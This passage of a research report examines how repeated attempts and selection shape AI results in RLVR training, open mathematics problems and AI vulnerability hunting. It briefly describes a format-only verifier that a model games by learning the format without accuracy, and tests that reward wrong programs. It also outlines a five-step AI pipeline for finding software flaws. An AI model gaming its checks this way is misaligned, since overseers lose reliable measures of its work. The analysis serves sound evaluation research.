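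For selection, the base model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and the verifier picked one. For training, the same verifier supplied the rewards for 80 steps. The trained model then answered each of 1,319 test questions once, and an exact verifier marked the answers. In one condition, the verifier used for selection and training reversed its verdict at random 10% of the time. In another, it checked only the answer's format. The "gain kept" columns give the improvement over the base model as a share of the improvement with an exact verifier.

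| Verifier | Selected from 32 | Gain kept | After training | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Format only | 21.3% | 1% | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

With 30% of verdicts flipped, selection kept only 14% of its gain. Two training runs kept 61% and 83% of theirs, though Hou measured the runs on different questions and after 60 steps.

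False positives explain the loss in selection, as with the weak verifier in the earlier example. On a question that the model solves 5% of the time, a verifier that misjudges 10% of the 32 answers accepts about 1.4 correct answers and 3.0 wrong ones.

Training combines thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely average out, and correct answers still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones. Hou goes too far in arguing that GRPO's division by the standard deviation, together with the optimiser's rescaling, removes the main effect of the noise exactly. Random flips also increase the spread of rewards within a group. At a success rate of 18%, flipping 10% of verdicts shrinks the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers by about 28%, and the optimiser may only partly make up for this.

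The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate loss. Hou trained only one model with the exact verifier, and the two runs with 10% flips differ by 3.8 points, or 15% of the whole gain. Hou also warns against comparing selection accuracy with training accuracy, since the two figures come from different questions.

Random flips are also an unusually harmless kind of error. The format-only verifier makes the same mistake every time, and the model trained on it learned to produce the right format 97% of the time while its accuracy rose by only a few points. Real tests tend to miss the same kinds of wrong program, as earlier sections described. Training on such tests would probably teach a model to write those programs.

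### Do trained models solve anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR mostly helps a model find solutions it could already find. They compared open models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of mathematics and physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

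Over the course of one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell. Adding a weak penalty (β = 0.001) for diverging from the starting model greatly reduced coverage at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also compared training with ideal selection. For each of the six training algorithms they tried, the trained model's single-attempt rate was more than 40 points below the base model's coverage at 256 attempts. A perfect selector choosing from 256 of the base model's answers would therefore have done far better than any of the trained models did with one answer.

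Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' coverage, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely solved. On the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, it did so for five of six such problems.

Distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger one, produced a different pattern. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. The distilled model had new material to learn from, whereas a model in RLVR normally sees only its own answers.

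### Replies about what coverage measures

Wen and colleagues object that coverage counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model given a thousand tries can find the right one by guessing. Their alternative measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought) are correct.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary coverage, but the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts when measured by CoT-pass@k, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. On two easier benchmarks, the base model needed only a few attempts to succeed, which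 left little room for a difference. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

The judge's errors could distort this result in either direction. One mistaken acceptance among 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved, which would probably help the base model more because it writes more flawed solutions. The trained model kept its lead, though, even when all of the judge's verdicts on a solution had to be positive. But the measure also requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the base model may get no credit for a valid solution that skips steps. Part of the gap could therefore come from how the two models present their work.

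Other replies concern the length of training. In ProRL, a 2025 project, developers trained models for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss of coverage. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subject areas and stopped before the models had explored much.

More training can also make the problem worse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the same set of problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the average single-attempt success rate on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

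One proposed explanation for lost coverage is training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that succeeds on one attempt in eight has practically 100% coverage at 256 attempts, so further practice can't raise coverage on that problem, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches and so reduce its chances on other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes the losses to problems that the model rarely solves, where training can commit it to a wrong approach before it finds a correct one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 92% chance of containing no correct one.

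To look for new abilities hidden by these losses, Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving more problems that it had solved before. Some of the new solutions must be due to chance, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

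Their other experiment is harder to explain by chance. They trained the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, with a reward of −1 for each. The model could only learn to avoid its mistakes, yet its coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher single-attempt success rates and higher coverage at 256 attempts for three model families. The method combines RLVR with guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limits. The teacher supplies outside information, as in distillation, so the result doesn't show that a model can achieve these gains by selecting among its own answers.

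### Matching the gain without training

If RLVR only makes likely answers likelier, a developer should get the same effect by favoring likely answers when sampling from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole answers in proportion to their original probability raised to the fourth power. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

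The procedure writes an answer in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours more probable text. It uses no answer key and never changes the model.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. GRPO training raised its score to 78.5%. Power sampling therefore recovered about 87% of the gain from training, and lowering the temperature recovered about two-thirds. Power sampling avoided the loss of coverage that came with training, but it used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

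Talwar and colleagues found that existing power samplers don't reach their target distribution and mostly just keep the most probable text they generate. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, a fast power sampler from *Power-SMC* (2026) scored 70.6% on MATH-500. A simpler method, which ran 16 answers in parallel and regularly replaced the least probable ones with copies of the most probable, scored 70.0%. So most of the gain came from ordinary selection based on the model's own probabilities.

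Power sampling no longer matches RLVR on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), RLVR raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling gave no consistent improvement.

They then combined the two models to generate answers. At each token, they compared the models' top choices, used the trained model's choice if the two differed, and otherwise sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but this mixture solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at set points, to imitate how the trained model paused to check its work, cut its accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model's contribution therefore depended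 heavily on where its tokens were used.

This result also weakens another piece of evidence from Yue and colleagues. On two AIME problems, they found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, as measured by an average over tokens. But a few unlikely choices barely change the average over a long answer. Suppose an answer of 6,200 tokens contains 250 choices that the base model would make half the time. These choices raise the answer's perplexity, the usual form of this average, by only about 3%, yet the base model would make all 250 about once in 10^75 attempts. Many real choices affect only wording, so the chance of an equally good answer is far higher, but we can't tell from the average how much higher.

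### What a crossing of the curves shows

By late 2026, researchers had reported crossings, near ties and cases with no crossing. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found no crossing in a version of OLMo-2-1B followed through 13 stages of training. The table compares this result with others from this section. "Selective" refers to a method from Chen, Zheng and colleagues that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves.

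| Experiment | One attempt, before and after | 256 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, GRPO (Chen, Zheng and colleagues) | 64.5%, 77.5% | 96.2%, 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO (Chen, Zheng and colleagues) | 7.4%, 10.8% | 53.3%, 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, selective (Chen, Zheng and colleagues) | 7.4%, 9.9% | 53.3%, 63.3% |
| AIME 2022–2025, Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.3%, 19.8% | 61.6%, 61.4% |
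| GSM8K, OLMo-2-1B (Bangera and Gupta) | 58.0%, 61.3% | 94.5%, 96.9% |

The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point rise in the third row comes from three of them. Still, the two AIME 2025 rows start from the same model, and one ends above that model's score while the other ends below it, which suggests that a crossing depends on the training recipe as well as the general method.

A crossing shows that, at that number of attempts, training removed more coverage than it added. The model may still solve some problems that it couldn't before. For example, coverage falls if training lets the model solve five new problems but makes it fail ten that it used to solve.

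A crossing also doesn't show that everything useful in the trained model was already in the base model's usual output. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the trained model's choices were more useful than its own coverage suggested. The mixture's lead over the base model was about as large but less certain, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim it proves that wholly new solutions exist.

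Curves that don't cross don't prove new ability either. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in 100, coverage at 256 attempts goes from 0.3% to 92%. An evaluator would see a new ability, though the base model could have solved the problem with enough attempts. Bangera and Gupta, whose curves didn't cross, conclude that the knowledge was already in the model before training. In a separate test, they trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 stages, which Bangera and Gupta take as a sign that training did not change how the model reasons.

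Part of the dispute is therefore about what "new" means. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so "the base model could already do it" means little without a limit on attempts. RLVR clearly adds ability when the limit is one attempt, but with several hundred attempts and a reliable verifier, the base model is sometimes the better generator. Training may already provide some of the gain that repeated attempts would otherwise add, which could be one reason newer models gain less from parallel runs.

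These experiments also don't test the largest systems. Their biggest model has 32 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with short answers. Longer training on more varied tasks gives a model more chances to transfer skills from easy problems to hard ones, and the odds formula doesn't account for this transfer.

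## Mathematical discoveries and the attempts nobody reports

Most of the training experiments used problems with known answers, so a program could mark every attempt. Open problems in mathematics have no answer key. AI systems solved many of them in 2026, and people did much of the selecting. They chose the problems, reran and steered the models, checked the results and decided what to publish.

### Choosing, prompting and checking

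Many of the solved problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of these problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

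They soon learned that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price then gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and kept going until he had one that looked workable. He couldn't judge the mathematics himself, but with Barreto's help he found mathematicians who could.

Even a correct proof could fail the last check, which was whether it was new. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. By January 4 the pair had solved Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

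The choice of list helped too. Erdős problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other areas. Bloom had already worked out the most sensible version of the questions that Erdős had left ambiguous. Price's results therefore depended on the model, the prompts, a second copy of the model acting as a verifier, several experts and Bloom's editing. They are weak evidence of the model's single-attempt success rate.

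### Successes without a denominator

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) writes the general claim about AI and research mathematics as a template, with each "some" to be filled in: some tools will manage some tasks, at some expense, with some supervision and some rate of success. An announced proof shows which tool completed which task, but often not the expense, the supervision or the success rate, because "successes are announced and failures are not".

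In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom divide Tao's criticism into four points. Developers don't report the problems their models failed on, and they often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Outsiders can't tell how heavily mathematicians guided the search, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody gives different models the same problems, so the announcements don't show which model is better.

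Leaving out failed attempts can make mathematical discoveries look far less expensive than they were. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results and said each cost less than $2,000. As Willison (2026) noted, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. At that price per problem, each success would have cost about $4,000 if OpenAI tried 20 problems and about $200,000 if it tried 1,000.

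Some early counts did include failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in early 2026 that the database showed success rates of 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Aletheia agent on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the agent settled 13, but for nine of these the answer was an old solution that the site had missed. The other four solutions were new, which is 0.6% of the conjectures tried.

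A second DeepMind team reported in May that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. The 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom examined the nine resolved statements and found that they belonged to seven problems, four of which were unambiguously solved. Whether a fifth was solved depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The last two remain open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

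### Sixty-eight conjectures on a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom's own study fixes the denominator in advance. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems then open on his site. His minimum standard was that a human who settled one could publish the result in a high-level journal. Despite its name, this test is different from the FrontierMath problems used in the experiment on token budgets.

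The conjectures are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A model had to prove the conjecture or its negation. A checker called Comparator then recompiled the proof in isolation and accepted it only if it proved exactly the original statement from Lean's standard axioms.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It could use a command line, mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but had no internet access or human help. Within an attempt, the model could write a proof, see Lean reject it and try again. This feedback differs from the oracle feedback on Humanity's Last Exam because any mathematician can run Lean on an unsolved problem.

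A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. One took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

The budget was higher than Adamczewski and Bloom intended, because OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra and they used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. The model also resolved a third conjecture in this run, but this actually cost $405, so they left it out of the score.

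They then made further attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets and different settings. These attempts raised the number of resolved conjectures from two to five.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74, on graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126, on the prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
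| #1, on sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548, on finding trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571, on how many edges a graph can have without containing another | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. For the benchmark run alone, Adamczewski and Bloom put the figure at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by the 3% success rate. The extra spending resolved more conjectures, but at a much higher cost for each.

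The model also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and resolved none. An average success rate of 2% per attempt would have produced at least one success about 97% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But the results can't rule out a lower rate, such as 0.5%, at which several hundred attempts per conjecture might succeed.

The 3% may understate the model's mathematical ability, because the model could find a valid argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Some arguments use standard theorems that nobody has added to Lean's library, and the model would have to prove those first.

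First Proof, another project with a fixed list, avoids this difficulty by using human referees. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that OpenAI tried all ten problems in the first batch. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one. Seven is the combined total for the four systems, so any one of them may have solved fewer.

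### The unit distance conjecture

The most famous success of early 2026 was reported without the number of attempts made. The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for any ε > 0, this number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

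OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems". It doesn't say how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve. The company asked outside mathematicians to examine the result, and nine of them wrote a companion paper. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their account of this proof doesn't establish how many other attempts there were.

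The successful attempt also involved a lot of searching. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, read the model's reasoning and found that it had run quickly through a vast array of ideas, most of them aimed at a counterexample. When it reached the crucial idea, it worked through the rest methodically.

After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute, and published the results as a chart. This is a good test of whether the original success was a fluke, because it distinguishes a model that finds the disproof in half its attempts from one that finds it once in a thousand.

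The chart can't show how often the model solves open problems in general, because OpenAI chose this problem for the measurement after the model had solved it. Suppose a model is given a list of 1,000 problems, and it solves each of ten problems in half of its attempts and never solves the rest. One attempt at each problem would produce about five solutions. If the developer then reran the model on any of those five, its success rate would be 50%, but its success rate over the whole list is 0.5%.

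In general, if the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, the average rate over N problems is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If the developer makes one attempt at each and reruns a randomly chosen success, the expected rate on the rerun is roughly

(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

The second is higher whenever the problems differ in difficulty, because a problem the model solves easily is more likely to be among the successes.

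Adamczewski and Bloom's data show the same gap. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures in the benchmark run, and all eight of its other attempts at those two succeeded, but it scored 3% on the whole list. Pooling every completed attempt gives about 7%, which overstates the average for the list because a disproportionate share of the repeat attempts were on the solved conjectures.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the result also doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. False proofs take up more of experts' time than attempts that end with no answer, because an expert has to read each one to find the mistake. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

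She also believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent a similar amount of time on it a month earlier. They had no particular reason to try, since most people in the field thought the conjecture was true. The solution also used algebraic number theory, which few of them would have applied to a geometry problem. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from "trawling through entire problem lists". On this view, the model succeeded partly because it could easily be put to work on a question that the right people weren't looking at. That is useful, but it's different from being better at mathematics than those people.

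### Best of several at the Olympiad

In 2025 Tao made a related point about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems had just reached gold-medal scores. If the developers of an AI system submit the best of several attempts, its result isn't comparable with that of a student who gets only one attempt.

Suppose a student has a 40% chance of solving each of the six problems, averaging 2.4 solutions. If six equally good students sat the exam separately and someone submitted the best answer to each problem, the combined entry would average 5.7 solutions, even though no student had improved. The person choosing would need to be able to recognise a correct proof.

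What a score measures depends on who chose the submitted answer. Google DeepMind's description of its 2025 system, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, says the system explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before giving a final answer. If that is the only selection, the score is a fair measure of returned-answer accuracy, since the system picked its own answer and would do the same for a user, but it isn't the underlying model's single-attempt success rate. If staff had read several finished answers and submitted the best, the score would also depend on their judgement. OpenAI won gold with a different model, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reported at the time that the company had not revealed its cost per problem.

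### What came with the proofs of autumn 2026

Three announcements dominated the autumn, and developers disclosed different things about each.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), describes a joint effort by 10,000 agents that cost millions of dollars in computing. Because the agents worked together, they can't be counted as 10,000 independent attempts, and the result can't be used to calculate a success rate for one agent.

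On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 results. This time the number of problems attempted was also reported. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says the company had given the model about 4,000. That suggests a rough success rate of 9%, but some of the results are partial progress, and the results may not correspond one-to-one with problems.

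OpenAI also said that nearly all the results came from one agent and one prompt. A company can run the same prompt many times, so this doesn't show how many attempts each problem received. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports the company's estimate that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the problems without a result took just as long, including them raises the figure to about 32 hours per result. Outsiders can't check any of this by running the model themselves, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

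On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

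The human help in this case is at least on record. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. To find out what Claude would do alone, someone would have to run it on the problem without the expert, perhaps many times.

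The table collects the results from this section that have a known set of problems or a published rate.

| Test | Problems tried | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of attempts, early 2026 | Erdős problems | Solved | 1% to 2% |
| Aletheia, January 2026 | 700 open conjectures | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's second agent, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 resolved | 2.5% |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 research problems | 7 solved by at least one of four systems | 70% |
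| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard conjectures | 2 resolved | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 problems | 372 groups of results | About 9% |

The shares can't be read as a trend, because the problem lists and definitions of success differ too much. A success rate in research mathematics means very little unless the reader knows which problems were attempted. First Proof's problems all had short proofs that their contributors already knew, while Bloom picked his 68 partly because people had failed to solve them for decades.

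### A proof checker can't tell what matters

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) notes that Lean settles whether a theorem is correct if the code states the problem faithfully. But Lean treats all correct theorems alike.

In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that produced an impressive-looking equation, and had a computer verify it. The equation contains the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function, but it simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2.

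Li and colleagues also study the problem mathematically. In their model, a generator has a perfect checker for valid statements and sees examples of valuable ones, which stand for the existing literature. It must produce valuable statements that are not in that literature. They prove that having the checker does not change the cases in which a generator can produce all the unseen valuable statements and nothing else. The checker removes false statements but does not help separate valuable ones from trivia.

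Their main theorem relates the share of valuable statements a generator can find to the amount of trivia it may produce. Let α be the share of valuable statements that the literature will eventually contain. In the hardest cases they construct, a generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements can find at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may produce trivia forever, even at a rate that shrinks towards zero, it can find 1 − α/2. With α at 20%, these limits are 10% and 90%. The theorem concerns infinite sequences and worst cases, so it doesn't predict how much trivia a real system will write, but it does suggest that someone will have to sort the results of a wide search.

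People have done that sorting for the Erdős problems. Bloom writes that many of the problems solved by AI were obscure, and that their solutions were simple modifications of known techniques. Others, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had remained unsolved despite many papers on them. A plain count gives both kinds the same weight. For the Epoch study, Bloom judged importance before any model ran, so his choice couldn't favour the problems that a model happened to solve.

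Mathematicians also need to understand correct proofs. Tao describes a chain of work that continues after verification, as mathematicians explain a result, absorb it and eventually fit it into the standard theory of the subject. AI speeds up the early steps much more than the later ones. We know the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can explain why yet. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

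### What one correct proof shows

A natural reply to the complaint about unreported attempts is that one correct proof of a hard theorem shows ability, however many attempts failed. We don't usually dismiss a mathematician's theorem because earlier attempts to prove it failed.

The reply is right that luck alone can't produce such a proof. If a program picked each token of a short, 1,000-token proof at random, and half of all possible tokens were acceptable at every step, which is far more than is realistic, the chance of a correct proof would be about one in 10^301. A computer making a trillion attempts per second since the beginning of the universe would have made fewer than 10^30 attempts.

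Doing better than random typing is a very low bar, though. A more realistic worry is that the model makes plausible moves, nearly always fails, and occasionally finds a combination that works by luck. How well this explains a success depends on the number of attempts. If a developer makes m attempts, the chance of at least one success is at most m times the average success rate per attempt, so a rate below 1/(20m) would give a less than 5% chance of any success. One proof therefore suggests a rate of at least one in 200 if the developer made ten attempts, or at least one in 20,000 if they made a thousand.

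So the reply works for reach but leaves reliability almost completely open. Even if m isn't disclosed, cost limits it. At $300 per attempt, a million dollars buys about 3,300 attempts, and one success among them would suggest a success rate of at least one in about 67,000. That minimum is far higher than random typing would achieve, but far lower than most readers of an announcement would assume.

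Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the companion paper, suggests a way to think about how much insight repeated attempts can replace. He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If a missing hint consists of k yes-or-no choices, the expert can try all 2^k possibilities. A thousand attempts can therefore make up for about ten such choices, and a million for about twenty, but the expert still has to do all the mathematics between the hints.

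Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. This is a single choice, but it counts for more than one because hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist. The second hint is to generalise the best known construction. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for the proof that settled Erdős's related problem on distinct distances. If he is right, part of what looks like insight in the model's disproof could have come from persistence, though he doesn't claim that it did.

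Repeated success is much harder to explain by persistence than a single success is. GPT-6 Astra disproved conjecture #74 in all six attempts, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six. A model that had found one argument by luck would be unlikely to succeed every time and in different ways.

The argument from a single success also holds only if the proof came from the model. Barreto and Price's solution to Problem 333 was correct, but Erdős had already solved the problem, and a model that has read a solution may only be repeating it. In a steered search like Alpöge's, the proof shows that the mathematician and the model could find it together, but the model may not be able to do so alone.

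## Software flaws found by AI: the model, the search and the filter

Announcements of mathematical proofs often leave out the failed attempts, but computer security has a fuller record of one search. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought so good at attacking software that it gave access only to selected partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for unknown flaws and, for some projects, gives the number of runs and the total cost. Anthropic has built stronger models since, but the account still shows what the model, the search and the filter each contributed.

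### From a codebase to a bug report

The search had five steps:

1. Claude rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, and one that handles data from the internet a 5.
2. Starting with the most promising files, the researchers gave each file to a separate agent, with a prompt that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and reported either a flaw with a demonstration or no flaw.
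3. For memory errors, which make up most of the published examples, a crash detector showed whether the demonstration really triggered one.
4. Another Mythos Preview agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and interesting. This removed genuine flaws that would affect almost nobody.
5. Professional security contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

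The second step is generation, and the other steps are selection. The model also rated the files and screened the reports, so a better model improves selection too.

The crash detector is a very good verifier. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, all 112 were real. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, don't cause a crash, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check such flaws nearly as well. Mozilla had the same experience with its own system, which one of its engineers, quoted in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, calls extremely reliable at removing false alarms as long as there is a clear test of success.

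In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but that doesn't show how many nonexistent flaws the model reported before anyone filtered its reports.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave more figures in May. The model had reported 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating. That is a good record for reports on real software, though Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the 1,752. The figures also don't answer Schneier and Lie's question about the unfiltered output. In June, Schneier (2026) was still objecting in *Anthropic’s Project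 Glasswing Update* that the company expected people to trust figures they couldn't check.

### What the OpenBSD flaw cost

The best-known discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Carlini and colleagues found it in a search of about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings (the table assumes 40). The run that found the flaw cost under $50.

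| Calculation | Result | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the successful run | Under $50 | All the other runs |
| Total divided by runs | Under $20 | Whether a run found anything |
| Total divided by this one flaw | Under $20,000 | The other findings |
| Total divided by all findings | Under $500 | How serious each finding is, and whether it is real |

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. To pay for only the successful run, someone would have to know in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed, and so which file to look in. Knowing that is a large part of the discovery.

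Attributing the whole $20,000 to one flaw can overstate its cost, since the same money also bought the other findings. The right figure depends on what the buyer wants. A maintainer who wants to fix as many flaws as possible should divide the total by the number of real flaws found, while an attacker who needs one serious flaw in OpenBSD should expect to pay for roughly the whole search.

Even $20,000 is an uncertain estimate of that attacker's cost, because it comes from a single search. If such a flaw turns up once in a thousand runs on average, another thousand runs would miss it about 37% of the time. The total also seems to cover only computing, and the contractors presumably charged for their time.

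As in mathematics, reports should include failed searches. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model had not turned any of the flaws it found into a working attack from another machine, though it did write attacks for someone who already had an account on the computer.

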